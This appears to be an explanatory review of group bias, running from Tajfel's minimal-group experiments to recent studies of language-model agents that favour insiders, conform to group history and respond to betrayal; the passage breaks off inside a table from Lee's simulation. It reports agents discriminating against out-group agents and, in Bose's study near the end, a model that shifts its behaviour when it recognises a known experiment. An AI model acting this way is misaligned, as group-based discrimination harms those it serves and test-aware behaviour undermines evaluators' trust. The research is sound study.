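# In-group favoritism and out-group hostility among AI agents

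## What group bias is, in people and in AI agents

Group bias is the tendency to treat others better or worse depending on their group. Social psychologists have measured it in people for about a century. Researchers have recently begun to look for it in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and in the agents that developers build from them. An agent is a language model that acts over several steps, often with memory, tools or messages from other agents. Companies increasingly run many agents side by side, and group bias could affect how those agents share information, divide resources and check one another's work.

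Group bias has two parts. In-group favoritism means treating members of one's own group better than someone with no affiliation, and out-group hostility means treating members of the other group worse than someone with no affiliation. The distinction comes from research on people, as do many of the experiments that researchers now run on AI agents.

### The minimal-group experiments

Around 1970 Henri Tajfel, a social psychologist in Bristol, England, set out to learn how little it takes to make people discriminate. *The Minimal Group Paradigm and its maximal impact* (Otten, 2016) describes his plan to start with groups that meant almost nothing, then add features one by one until bias appeared. Bias appeared in the first groups, before he had added anything. Tajfel reported the result in *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination* (1970), and he and three colleagues published a fuller account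 in 1971.

The subjects were 64 schoolboys aged 14 and 15, according to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*. The experimenters showed them clusters of dots, asked them to guess the number, and told each boy in private that he was an "overestimator" or an "underestimator". In another version, they told the boys they were grouped by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. The experimenters actually assigned the groups at random, whatever the boys' guesses or preferences. No boy knew who else was in his group.

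Each boy then worked alone through a booklet of payoff matrices. Each matrix was a row of paired numbers, and the pair he picked determined how much money two other boys would get. He knew those two only by code number and group, and he could never give anything to himself. According to a textbook from Lumen Learning, the boys split the rewards more or less evenly when both recipients came from the same group, whichever group that was. When the recipients came from different groups, the boys still gave fairness some weight but favored their own group.

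The boys also gave up some of their own group's money to widen its lead. Otten illustrates this with a choice between two options: 12 points for the in-group and 11 for the out-group, or 11 for the in-group and 9 for the out-group. The second option gives the in-group one point less but widens its lead from one point to two. In some of the experiments, widening the lead influenced the boys' choices more than increasing the in-group's total did.

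Psychologists now call a group like this, defined by an arbitrary label with no shared history or interest, a minimal group. Critics soon objected that the boys might have discriminated because the experimenters, by mentioning groups, seemed to expect it. Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, answered that few subjects guessed the hypothesis, and that those few did not always go along with it. They added that the objection leaves unexplained why a bare hint about groups produces competition so much more easily than cooperation. A 1973 experiment tested whether the boys were simply favoring people who resembled them. The bias remained when the experimenters announced that the groups were random.

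The finding has held up. *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, describes a 2025 study that found favoritism in all 20 countries it covered, though its size varied. The paper also summarizes a 2017 meta-analysis in which bias grew when experimenters primed people with loyalty or competition and shrank when they stressed equality. The wording around a group label in an AI agent's instructions will probably affect the agent's bias too.

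### Two explanations

Tajfel's result fit poorly with the leading theory of the time. Muzafer Sherif had studied boys at holiday camps, where the staff let friendships form and then put the friends into opposing groups. The groups competed in contests that only one of them could win, and the friendships broke down easily. The psychologist Donald Campbell named this line of work realistic group conflict theory and summarized it in the hypothesis that "real conflict of group interests causes intergroup conflict". On this view, groups become hostile when they compete for scarce things such as wealth, power or prestige, and loyalty to one's own group is largely a by-product of that conflict. The hostility eases when the groups need each other to reach a goal.

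But Tajfel's boys had nothing to fight over. Tajfel and Turner proposed social identity theory to explain their behavior. According to the theory, people want to think well of themselves, and part of their self-image comes from the groups they belong to. A group can only be good or bad in comparison with other groups, so people look for comparisons that their own group wins. Money was the only thing the boys could compare in the booklets, which would explain why a boy might prefer a lead of two points to a larger sum. For the theory to apply, people have to identify with their group, and the other group has to be a relevant rival. In one experiment, Turner and a colleague found that children discriminated more against a group whose performance was comparable to their own than against one where comparison was irrelevant.

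Tajfel and Turner meant to supplement the competition theory. They accepted the strong evidence that real conflicts of interest produce hostility, but argued that such conflicts are not always necessary or sufficient for it. Many subordinate groups, for instance, had long looked up to the groups that dominated them, although a theory of pure competition predicts resentment.

Of the two explanations, competition applies more easily to AI agents, because it requires only incompatible goals, which a designer can give them in a sentence. Social identity theory says people favor their group to protect their self-esteem, and it is far from clear that a language model has any. A model could show the same bias because it learned from text written by people who have it. So an agent that divided points the way Tajfel's boys did would reproduce his result without confirming his explanation.

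### Favoritism does not imply hostility

Gordon Allport argued in 1954 that attachment to one's own group comes first and can accompany anything from mild liking of outsiders to hatred. The sociologist William Graham Sumner had claimed in 1906 that loyalty to insiders and dislike of outsiders rise and fall together. Brewer (1999) reviewed the evidence in *The Psychology of Prejudice* and agreed with Allport.

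Her most direct evidence came from a survey of 30 ethnic groups in East Africa that she and Campbell published in 1976. Almost every group rated itself above all the others on qualities such as trustworthiness, friendliness and honesty. But the correlation between how highly a group rated itself and how much distance it kept from outsiders was about zero, whereas Sumner's view implied that the groups with the highest opinion of themselves would keep the most distance.

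Brewer also pointed to minimal-group experiments in which people handed out costs or penalties instead of rewards. The bias nearly vanished, as if people were willing to help their own side more but reluctant to hurt the other. This second piece of evidence now looks weaker. Otten, writing in 2016, still treated the difference between rewards and penalties as established, but Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues describe the findings as inconsistent, since a few studies confirm the pattern and others do not find it. Brewer's main claim can still hold, because the East African result does not depend on these experiments.

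Favoritism still does harm, and someone who loses a job or a loan because of it is hurt about as much as if the motive had been hostility. Brewer noted that even without hatred, people help outsiders less in ambiguous situations and less often give them the benefit of the doubt. *With malice toward none* (2014) argues that helping an advantaged group produces unequal treatment at least as readily as harming a disadvantaged one.

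It makes a large difference to what happens next. Somebody who merely prefers insiders has no reason to spend anything on hurting outsiders, while somebody hostile may do so even at a loss. Brewer set out several conditions under which favoritism tends to turn into hostility:

- The group comes to see its own rules as absolute moral truths.
- It believes that the other group threatens it.
- It has to cooperate with people it does not trust.
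- Both groups measure their worth on the same scale, so that one can rise only if the other falls.
- Leaders stir up the division to gain power.

A 1998 South African study shows that threat can play a part in hostility toward other groups. Black South Africans who identified more strongly with their own group had more negative attitudes toward Afrikaners, with whom they saw themselves in conflict. How strongly they identified with their group was unrelated to their attitudes toward English-speaking whites.

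### Why a neutral baseline is needed

Most experiments compare how people treat insiders with how they treat outsiders. This comparison can show a gap, but not whether it comes from favoritism toward insiders, hostility toward outsiders, or both. To distinguish these, researchers can also measure how the same person or agent treats a party with no group label, and use that as a neutral baseline.

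Suppose an agent gives 6 points to an insider, 5 to an unaffiliated party and 1 to an outsider. The unaffiliated party's amount is the baseline. Favoritism is the insider's amount minus the baseline, 6 − 5 = 1, and hostility is the baseline minus the outsider's amount, 5 − 1 = 4. This agent shows mild favoritism and strong hostility, which add up to the 5-point gap between insider and outsider. If it had given the unaffiliated party 2 points instead, the gap would still be 5, but favoritism would account for 4 points and hostility for 1. An experimenter who recorded only the insider's and outsider's amounts could not tell these two agents apart.

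Tajfel's data contain an example of this ambiguity. Tajfel and Turner reported that subjects came closer to the largest possible joint payout when they divided money between two insiders than when they divided it between two outsiders. Giving the outsiders less benefited no insider, so it looks like spite, but it could equally be that subjects treated outsiders ordinarily and were especially generous to insiders. Telling these explanations apart would require a comparison with a pair of unlabeled recipients.

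Even with an unlabeled party as a baseline, in-group favoritism can be hard to distinguish from out-group hostility. If points come from a fixed pot, an agent that favors insiders may leave outsiders with less without bearing them any ill will. Separating the two motives then requires games in which an agent can help its own group without hurting the other. The baseline may also not be perfectly neutral, since the agent may guess at the unlabeled party's identity.

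### Which groups an agent could belong to

A coalition is a set of agents that act together or treat one another as being on the same side. Studies of bias in agents have defined the sides in three ways.

- **AI or human.** The experimenter tells the agent that its counterpart is another AI system or a person, and compares how it treats each.
- **Same or different model family.** A family is a set of models that one developer builds along similar lines, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude models.
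- **Assigned label.** The experimenter writes a team name or some other arbitrary tag into the agents' instructions.

Only the assigned label comes close to Tajfel's minimal group. The words "human" and "AI" already carry many associations, because people have written so much, in fiction and elsewhere, about machines and their makers. Developers also train most commercial models to be helpful to people, so a model that treats a human better than another AI may be following its training rather than taking a side. Models in the same family, made by one developer, may write alike and make the same mistakes, so one could rate another highly because its answers look familiar rather than because they belong to the same group. A random label removes these complications, but experiments that use one provide little evidence about the boundaries that agents will meet outside the laboratory.

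The boundaries can also cut across each other. An agent might share a team with a human and with a model from a rival company, while a model from its own family is on the opposing team. Brewer argued that such overlapping memberships lower the risk of conflict among people, because their loyalties are split among several groups. It would be useful to know whether the same holds for agents.

### Early evidence from sentence completion

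Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, ran the first large test of language models for this general kind of bias, as opposed to prejudice against a particular sex, race or religion. They tested 77 models, ranging from small ones released in 2019 to GPT-4. Each model completed sentences beginning "We are" or "They are" until the researchers had 1,000 usable sentences of each kind. A separate program classified every sentence as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers counted a model as favoring the in-group if its "We are" sentences were more likely to be positive than its "They are" sentences, and as hostile to the out-group if its "They are" sentences were more likely to be negative. They adjusted both comparisons for sentence length and variety of vocabulary.

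Of the 56 models that could work from the bare two-word prompt, 52 showed favoritism by this measure and 50 showed hostility. Across all 56, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are" than after "They are", and the odds of a negative sentence were 115% higher after "They are". Human writing from four large web collections, of the kind developers use to train models, showed the same biases, with odds 68% and 70% higher.

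That resemblance suggests that the models learned the bias from their training text. Savcisens (2025), in *Large language models act as if they are part of a group*, thought this was probably the case, and Hu and colleagues had already tested the idea directly. They gave several older models further training on Twitter posts by American Republicans and Democrats. The odds of a negative sentence were 83% higher for "They are" than for "We are" before this training and 550% higher after it. One small model trained on Republican posts wrote "They are the evil Democrats who have failed America." When the researchers removed positive sentences about "us" and negative sentences about "them" from the posts before training, that small model's bias ended up at about its original level or lower. The result is a little circular, since they filtered out what they then measured, but it shows that the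 bias depends on the training text.

The models people use every day get additional training after they learn to predict text. In instruction tuning, developers train a model on examples of instructions paired with suitable responses. In preference tuning, they adjust it based on human judgments of its answers. Hu and colleagues found less bias in models with such training, and several of these models showed no statistically significant favoritism or hostility. They also compared tuned models with untuned versions of similar design. Instruction tuning lowered hostility but did not significantly lower favoritism, while preference tuning lowered both.

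Some of that improvement may come from how the researchers prompted the models. Most chat models cannot do much with only the words "We are" or "They are", so the researchers gave them a random sentence from the web as context and asked them to write a sentence beginning with those words. Among the few models that could handle both kinds of prompt, the longer one reduced both biases in one model and increased both in another. The results also depend on the measure used. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (2026) reports that instruction tuning often narrowed the gap in sentiment between "we" and "they" sentences in Chinese models, but gaps in toxicity, meaning abusive language, were more persistent.

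The study by Hu and colleagues also has no neutral baseline. It compares "we" only with "they", so the hostility it reports could be an ordinary tone about other people next to an unusually warm tone about "us". It is also unclear whether the "we" includes the model. When GPT-2 wrote "We are a group of talented young people", it was continuing the sort of sentence that people put on websites, and nothing in the sentence places GPT-2 in a group with other AI systems.

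The main limitation of Hu and colleagues' study is that it measured what models wrote, not how they acted. The models had no points to divide and no counterpart to help or harm. A model might write unkindly about an unspecified "they" but still split a reward evenly, or split it unevenly even though its developers trained it to write politely. Later researchers therefore gave agents something to allocate.

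## What a group label does and what shared history adds

Messi Lee, an independent researcher in Seoul, repeated Tajfel's experiment with AI agents in *Toward a Social Psychology of AI* (2026). Lee sorted the agents into arbitrary groups, asked each to make a single allocation without giving up anything of its own, and reported that they reproduced a human-like minimal-group bias. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) found the same favoritism but attributed most of it to agents copying what they had seen group members do. On Chen's account, a label has only a small effect once an agent has to give up points of its own.

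If models have a built-in preference for insiders, it should appear wherever somebody sorts agents into groups. If they instead copy what they see, a group whose members start out fair should stay fair.

### How the experiment worked

Chen built societies of eight agents and split each into two groups with names such as Blue and Gold or Circle and Square. Chen reshuffled the names for every society so that none of them meant anything, and identified the agents to one another only by handles, from A1 to A8.

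In each of ten rounds, every agent in a society divided ten points between two others, one from its own group and one from the other group. The software recorded each division in the logs of the agents involved, along with everyone's group. A line might show that A7 of the Blue team gave 4 points to an agent on the Gold team and 6 to A2, also Blue. After ten rounds, an agent's log, which was its history, held about thirty such events. The agents remembered nothing between decisions except what the prompt contained, so Chen could remove an agent's history by leaving out the log.

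Each agent then divided ten points between an insider and an outsider in a series of separate choices. Chen paired choices that differed in one respect, such as whether the prompt included the log or showed the candidates' groups.

The choices also came in two versions. In the free version, the agent divided all ten points between the two candidates, and its prompt included the words "you receive nothing either way". In the costly version, the agent could keep points for itself, so it lost every point it gave away. Tajfel's schoolboys, who could never give anything to themselves, had faced the free version, as had the agents in every published minimal-group study of language models that Chen could find. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026), for instance, the participant divides resources between two recipients.

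Chen tested fifteen OpenAI models and repeated the main tests on three of Anthropic's Claude models. In all, the experiments used about 4,400 societies and 3.3 million model calls.

### Measuring the two effects

Chen scored each choice by subtracting the outsider's points from the insider's:

*favoritism = insider's points − outsider's points*

The label effect, which Chen calls the "cue effect", is the favoritism that a visible label produces without any history. The history effect is what the log adds when the label is already visible:

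*label effect = favoritism with labels and no history − favoritism with neither*

*history effect = favoritism with labels and history − favoritism with labels and no history*

"Favoritism" here means the whole gap between insider and outsider, because the main choices included no neutral baseline.

The results for one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-terra, show how much the two versions differ:

| gpt-5.6-terra | Free | Costly |
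|---|---|---|
| Label effect | 9.57 | 2.25 |
| History effect | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| Sum | 10.00 | 10.00 |

In the free version with no labels or history, the agent had no reason to prefer either candidate, so it presumably split the points about evenly, for a favoritism of about 0. Showing the labels raised favoritism by 9.57, which means the agent gave the insider about 9.8 points and the outsider about 0.2. Adding the log raised favoritism by another 0.43, to the maximum of 10.

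In the costly version, the labels raised favoritism by only 2.25 and the log raised it by another 7.75, again for a total of 10. An agent with a history therefore gave the insider everything in both versions. In the free version, the label alone raised favoritism almost to the top of the scale, which left the history almost nothing to add. A researcher who used only that version would conclude that history hardly matters.

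Most of the OpenAI models followed this pattern. Twelve of the fifteen had a label effect above 3 points when giving was free. The effect fell in all twelve when giving had a cost, and their median dropped from about 6 points to about 2. In the costly version, the history effect was positive in thirteen models and about 3.5 to 8 points in eleven of them.

Chen also changed the free prompt one phrase at a time to learn why its label effect was so large. With the original prompt, between 54% and 58% of answers gave one candidate all ten points. Deleting only the sentence that said the agent would receive nothing lowered that share to 25%, and letting the agent keep points lowered it to zero. Chen concludes that being free to divide the points makes the model more likely to act out its group membership, much as critics had suspected of the boys in Tajfel's experiments.

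Part of the drop in the label effect is arithmetic, however. An agent that keeps some of its points has fewer left to divide, so its favoritism cannot be as large. In the phrase-by-phrase test, agents that could keep points kept about four of the ten, and the label effect fell to about 2.6. If the agents split points evenly when they saw no labels, an effect of 2.6 means that the insider got about 4.3 of the remaining six points and the outsider about 1.7. The label therefore still clearly influenced the split, although Chen describes it as almost even.

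The same arithmetic inflates the history effect. Agents without a history kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points, depending on the model, while agents with one kept 2.8 or fewer on all but two models. Suppose an agent keeps 6 points and gives the insider 4 when it has no history, but gives the insider all 10 when it has one. Its history effect is 6, although the outsider gets nothing in both cases. Some of the effect Chen measured is therefore a general increase in generosity, which the agents directed at insiders. The experiments with invented histories, described below, give better evidence that history also changes whom an agent prefers.

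### How far the history effect extends

The history effect grew with the number of rounds the agents had played. Chen compared societies with 0, 2, 5, 10 and 20 rounds. Favoritism was close to its ceiling after 2 rounds on gpt-5.6-terra and gpt-5.6-luna, but it was still rising between 10 and 20 rounds on gpt-4.1, gpt-5.1, gpt-5.2 and o3.

The history effect also applied to strangers. Chen introduced two new agents, one from each group, with a single log entry showing that they had joined and had not interacted with anyone. On gpt-4.1-mini, the history effect was 3.77 points for peers the agent had played with and 3.49 points for these newcomers. The effect extended to strangers in thirteen of the fifteen OpenAI models. Since the newcomers had no past interactions, the agents must have used the group label to apply what they had seen to someone new.

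These figures depend on how the prompt is worded. Chen tried four wordings: the original, a plain-prose version, a compressed list of keys and values, and one that used "team" instead of "group". In the free version, the label effect moved by 3 to 5 points between wordings. In the costly version, the label effect stayed small, but the history effect varied by more than 2 points on eight of the fifteen models. The plain-prose wording eliminated the history effect on gpt-4.1-mini, from 3.77 to −0.10, and removed most of it on gpt-4o. The history effect stayed above 2 points under all four wordings on the nine stronger models, and Chen makes the full claim about history only for those nine.

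### Histories that Chen wrote

In the live societies, the history came from the agents' own actions, so an agent that favored insiders after ten rounds might have been copying its peers, or it might have had a lasting preference that had shaped those rounds. Chen separated these possibilities by replacing the live rounds with invented logs.

In one log, each group favored itself. In another, everyone split the points evenly. In a third, the agent's own group favored the other group. In a fourth, each group generally favored itself, but the in-group candidate for the next choice had given the agent 0 to 2 points every time, while the out-group candidate had given it 8 to 10. The agent then made an allocation that required it to give something up. Chen hid the labels for that choice, but the agent could still look up both candidates' groups in its log.

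The table gives the resulting favoritism for seven of the eighteen models. A negative number means that the agent gave the outsider more.

| Model | Each group favored itself | Everyone split evenly | Own group favored the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| gpt-4.1 | 6.4 | 0.8 | −6.4 | −1.6 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
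| gpt-6-astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2 | 0.9 | −5.4 | −0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

After an even-handed history, favoritism was between 0 and 1.6 points in every model. When the agent had watched its own group favor the other group, all eighteen models did the same. A strong built-in preference for insiders should have persisted after at least one of these histories. The reversal is also hard to explain as a model repeating Tajfel's result, because nothing in that result would lead it to favor the other group.

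A simpler explanation than copying the group, though, is that agents repay whoever has been generous to them. Insiders who favor the other side also give the agent itself less, so repayment alone would produce much the same numbers. Two of Chen's results suggest that repayment is not the full explanation. First, Chen gave agents a log of only their own past allocations, all favoring insiders, so they had received nothing to repay. On gpt-5.6-terra, favoritism was still 6.3 points. Second, the live histories changed how agents treated strangers who had just joined and so had given them nothing. "Conformity" in Chen's sense therefore covers both following what others do and continuing what one has done before.

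### Recognizing individuals

In the live societies, agents with a history kept favoring insiders after Chen hid the group labels. An agent with a log does not need the labels, because it can see that the candidate is A2 and remember that A2 is Blue. Researchers had taken this continued favoritism as a sign of lasting group bias. *Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents* (Lee, 2026), which used a 500-turn simulation, described it as a bias that "standard audits miss" (quoted in Chen).

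Chen tested this by giving the two candidates new random handles and leaving the log unchanged. With the labels still hidden, favoritism dropped to about zero on fourteen of the fifteen OpenAI models. The drop was 5.9 points on gpt-4.1 and the full 10 points on gpt-5.6-luna. With the labels visible, the new handles made no difference on eleven models and changed favoritism by at most 1.4 points on the others. So an agent needs either a familiar handle or a group label to connect a candidate with the log.

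Names and labels can also conflict, as in the last column of the table above. Eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider than to the stingy insider, while the four smallest preferred the insider. Showing the labels for this choice moved some mid-sized models, including gpt-4.1 and gpt-4o, back toward the insider.

A stronger model is probably better at keeping track of who did what in a long log, which would explain the split by size. If so, smaller models, which are cheaper to run in large numbers, are more likely to judge an agent by its group even when they have better information about the agent itself.

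### Models that split evenly

Three of the eighteen models showed almost no favoritism in live societies. OpenAI's gpt-6-astra split the points 5 and 5 in 590 of 592 replies. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 also split them evenly, whether or not giving had a cost. Someone who tested only live societies would call all three unbiased.

gpt-6-astra was fair in live play, but it favored insiders by 5.6 points after reading an invented history in which each group favored itself. A history of only other agents' favoritism led it to favor insiders by 5.0 points, while a history of only its own had almost no effect, at 0.2 points. Chen's explanation is that every agent in live play opened with an even split, so every agent saw a fair group and went on being fair. Sonnet 5.5 behaved similarly. It favored insiders by 5.7 points after the history in which each group favored itself, and outsiders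 by 5.9 points after one in which its own group had favored outsiders.

Opus 5.5, by contrast, favored insiders by only 0.8 points even after watching each group favor itself. It did copy its group's generosity toward outsiders, and it repaid a generous outsider. Chen suggests that the model has a built-in reluctance to favor its own side. If so, conformity alone cannot explain how these models behave.

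For someone deploying agents, gpt-6-astra and Sonnet 5.5 are the more worrying models. Both pass a test among copies of themselves, but they would probably favor their own group in a system where other agents already favor theirs.

### Betrayal and repair

If agents base their loyalty on how their group behaves, they should stop being loyal when the group mistreats them. Chen tested this by adding five scripted rounds to each agent's real history. In one continuation, two named members of the agent's own group persecuted it while the rest of the group went along. In another, the out-group excluded, blamed and robbed the agent's group.

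Chen measured the result with point allocations and a questionnaire. In one item, the agent rated from 1 to 7 how strongly it identified with each group. The score is the rating for its own group minus the rating for the other group, so it ranges from −6 to +6. These ratings are self-reports, which are weaker evidence than how the agent allocates its points.

Persecution by its own group turned the agent's score from strongly positive to negative on every model. On twelve of the fifteen OpenAI models, persecuted agents also gave far less to insiders who had taken no direct part in the persecution. On most models, the agents kept 8 or 9 of their 10 points. They did not redirect points to the other group, or to a neutral third group when one existed. When an agent had to divide points between one of its persecutors and an uninvolved outsider, it gave the persecutor about zero on fourteen models.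 Identification had not recovered after three quiet rounds.

Chen then compared four ways the story could continue in round 16. Nothing happened, the persecutors apologized, the persecutors returned the points they had taken, or the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them. The results for gpt-5.6-terra, fifteen rounds after the persecution ended, were typical in their order:

| Round 16 | Identification just after the betrayal | Identification 15 rounds later | Favoritism 15 rounds later |
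|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.5 | −1.3 | 2.3 |
| Apology | −1.3 | −0.1 | 6.1 |
| Points returned | −1.3 | +0.3 | 6.9 |
| Reprimand by the group | −1.2 | +1.6 | 9.3 |

The reprimand worked best on fourteen of the fifteen models. Apologizing and returning the points came next, with about equal effect. None of the three restored what victims gave to the persecutors themselves, which stayed at about zero on the stronger models.

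Chen had expected this order. An apology is evidence about the two members who apologized, while a reprimand is evidence about what the group as a whole accepts. The result also has a simpler explanation. The rest of the group had gone along with the persecution, and the reprimand was the only remedy in which those members changed their behavior. An agent that only kept a record of each individual would therefore have reason to trust them more afterward.

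Persecution by the other group, the kind of threat Brewer linked to hostility in people, had no consistent effect. It raised favoritism toward insiders by 2.4 points on gpt-4o and lowered it by 2.0 on gpt-5.1. On gpt-6-astra, identification with its own group rose by 4.5 points. The model changed how it treated peers it knew, but not how it treated insiders it had never met.

Chen also let agents leave their group. With only two groups, agents persecuted by the other group could leave only by joining it, and almost none said they would. Chen then added a neutral third group and made switching use up 3 of an agent's 10 points. On fourteen models, 92% to 100% of agents persecuted by their own group gave up the points to leave. Among agents persecuted by the other group, all of those on gpt-4.1, gpt-4o and gpt-6-astra did so, as did 30% to 72% on several other models, and most of those who left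 joined the neutral group. On some of these models, agents had never said in the questionnaire that they would leave, so the questionnaire alone would have misjudged their loyalty.

### When one member cheats or wins

In a betrayal, the whole group is involved because the bystanders side with the persecutors. Chen also tested events that involved only one member, such as an insider caught cheating. Agents gave the cheater nothing on fourteen of the fifteen models, and on fourteen models nearly all of them gave up a point to disavow it publicly. They treated the other insiders almost exactly as before. This fits Chen's account, since one member's cheating does not change how the group as a whole has treated anyone.

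People often judge a misbehaving insider more harshly than an outsider who did the same thing, which psychologists call the black sheep effect. Chen found no sign of it in the models, and several were more lenient toward the insider, by 1 to 4.3 points.

Agents' generosity to the group in general hardly changed when a tournament winner shared the prize with the group. Chen had predicted an increase, because sharing is a visible act of kindness by an insider. After seeing the result, Chen suggested that agents infer a norm from repeated behavior, and that a single act changes only one member's reputation. This explanation doesn't quite fit the public reprimand, which was also a single event but had a large effect. However, the reprimand came from the rest of the group and not from one member.

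### Offers to change group

Social identity theory predicts that people in a low-status group will try to move up if they can. Chen tested this prediction with three groups of four agents. Agents in the first group started with 100 to 110 points each, those in the second with 50 to 60, and those in the third with 0 to 10. All the agents could see each other's wealth. After the ten rounds, each agent could switch groups for free and keep its wealth.

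Hardly any agents accepted the offer to move. On eight of the fifteen models none did, and on six more at most 10% did. Even in the poor group, only 0% to 8% of agents moved. They usually explained that they stayed because the members of their group had returned their support.

Agents were much more likely to switch groups when another group invited them than when they were merely free to switch. When the richest other group invited an agent to join, every agent on gpt-4o-mini accepted, as did 93% on gpt-4o and about half on gpt-4.1-mini and gpt-5.1. On six other OpenAI models, mostly stronger ones and including gpt-5.4, gpt-5.6-terra and o3, 3% or fewer accepted, and on the three Claude models 2% or fewer did. Those six OpenAI models also showed the strongest favoritism after a shared history, so a designer who chose one of them for its loyalty to a team would get the favoritism too. But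 the two traits do not always occur together, since agents on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 almost always turned down the invitation and still split points evenly in live play.

Chen then scripted what happened next to agents that stayed in their group and agents that changed groups. On fourteen models, an agent that had changed groups gave more to a stranger from its new group than to a stranger from its old one, with a difference of 9.8 points on gpt-5.6-terra. Some models, including gpt-5.6-luna and o3, kept rewarding former groupmates who had been good to them. Agents on gpt-5.6-terra instead gave their points to the new group, even though most still said they preferred the old one.

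Members of the new group gave little to an agent that had just arrived. On eleven models, an established member got about 9 points and a newcomer about 1. No model punished agents that had left.

When Chen removed the visible wealth figures, favoritism on gpt-4.1-mini rose from 4.0 points to 6.7. A simulation of inequality that shows every agent's wealth could therefore underestimate how much the agents favor their own group.

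### Human-like bias or conformity

Lee and Chen agree that agents with only an arbitrary group label favor insiders when giving is free. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) cites Lee's study as showing that arbitrary groups reproduce the minimal-group effect, and the version of Chen's experiment in which giving was free reproduced it on most of the OpenAI models. Lee and Chen disagree about what that favoritism means.

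In Lee's favor, the comparison with Tajfel is fair. The boys in Tajfel's experiments also gave up nothing by discriminating, so if allocations made without a sacrifice prove little about agents, they should also prove less about people than psychologists have thought. The label effect also persisted when giving used up points, though it shrank to a median of about 2 points out of 10, partly because agents had fewer points left to divide.

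Conformity also cannot explain how favoritism begins in a live history. The first round has no earlier behavior to copy, so any favoritism in it must come from the label or something else in the prompt. A small initial bias may be enough, since later rounds can build on it. Consistent with this, gpt-6-astra started with even splits and did not develop a bias. Most of Chen's later experiments used the free version, where the label effect is largest, for the ten opening rounds, so their histories probably contained more favoritism than a costly game would have produced.

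Chen's stronger evidence comes from the later results, in which the same agent favored insiders, split evenly or favored outsiders depending on the log. A stable attachment to one's group would not vary this way. The free results also seem less human on closer inspection. Tajfel's boys still gave fairness some weight, while gpt-5.6-terra gave the outsider almost nothing. That is closer to an exaggerated performance of group loyalty than to the boys' behavior, although the two tasks offered different choices.

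Some models may act this way because they recognize the experiment. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested for this with Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which several confederates give the same obviously wrong answer before the subject replies. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B never followed the wrong majority when the prompt described a routine task. When the prompt named the Asch experiment, it followed the majority 83% of the time on the textbook version and 39% of the time on a version with invented symbols. Chen's reversed histories make recitation an unlikely explanation for the history effect, but they do not rule it out for the label effect, which Chen measured without a history and with a task that closely resembles Tajfel's.

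Bose found that the model ignored a unanimous majority when it could see the right answer for itself. Dividing ten points has no right answer, so an agent may reasonably take other agents' behavior as a guide to what the task calls for. Agents that conform to a group's way of sharing might still resist its mistakes about facts.

Bose also ran a minimal-group task, in which gpt-oss-120B often refused to allocate anything. Adding one sentence about the agent's personality sharply reduced the refusals, whether it described the agent as agreeable or skeptical. Any measure of favoritism from such a task leaves out the refusals, and a small change in the prompt can alter which cases the model refuses.

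The evidence so far fits a mix of the two explanations better than either alone. A label makes many models modestly favor insiders, and what the agents then see one another do can increase, cancel or reverse that favoritism. Designers could therefore start a group of agents with a record of even-handed behavior, which would not help if the bias were fixed. In Chen's experiments such a record held favoritism to 1.6 points or less on every model, but Chen measured it in a single choice right after the scripted rounds. Whether the effect would last through a long run with real conflicts of interest is unknown.

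Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI's models. Chen ran only six of the tests on the three Claude models, some of them in reduced form, and did not include the most capable Claude model. Two of the three Claude models split evenly in live play, compared with one of the fifteen OpenAI models, so the typical pattern could look quite different in a broader sample. After a shared history, the strongest OpenAI models give insiders every point they give away, so the tests cannot detect any larger effect in them. For finer detail, Chen had to rely on the older gpt-4.x models, where a change of wording can make the history effect disappear.

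## How bias grows through repeated interaction

In several of Chen's models, favoritism was still rising after ten rounds, so a small initial bias might grow large if agents work together for much longer. Lee examined this possibility in the 500-turn simulation that Chen later reinterpreted.

### Lee's simulation

Lee put 20 agents in a shared social setting, half in a group called Kappa and half in a group called Tilon. On each turn, one agent met a randomly chosen partner and picked one of six actions: compliment, cooperate, offer an alliance, stay neutral, gossip or criticize.

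The software kept a score from 0 to 1 for how much each agent trusted each of the others. All scores started at 0.5. Cooperating raised trust by 0.20, a compliment by 0.15 and an alliance offer by 0.10. Staying neutral changed nothing, while gossip lowered trust by 0.05 and criticism by 0.15. The friendly actions raised both agents' trust in each other, so if one agent complimented another, each trusted the other 0.15 more. On every turn, the prompt showed the agent its trust in all 19 others, along with a short personality description and a summary of past events.

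Lee compared three conditions:

- **Labels hidden.** The agent did not see which group its partner belonged to.
- **Labels visible.** The prompt gave the group of every agent.
- **Cooperation rationed.** Labels were visible, and an agent could cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in every ten of its own turns.

Lee ran each condition 20 times on each of six open-weight models, for 360 simulations in total. The models had 7 to 12 billion parameters and were much smaller than the leading commercial models.

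### Measuring trust and behavior

Lee's first measure is in-group trust bias, which compares the trust scores at the end of a run:

*trust bias = agent's average trust in its own group − its average trust in the other group*

The second is action homophily. Homophily is the sociological term for a preference for similar others, and this measure compares what agents do on a typical turn:

*action homophily = average change in trust when the partner is an insider − average change when the partner is an outsider*

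Action homophily is closer to the model's own behavior, because trust bias also depends on how the software adds up the scores.

With labels hidden, average trust bias was within 0.008 of zero on every model. With labels visible, all six models treated insiders better:

| Model | Action homophily, labels visible | Trust bias, labels visible | Trust bias, cooperation rationed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.054 | 0.100 | 0.062 |
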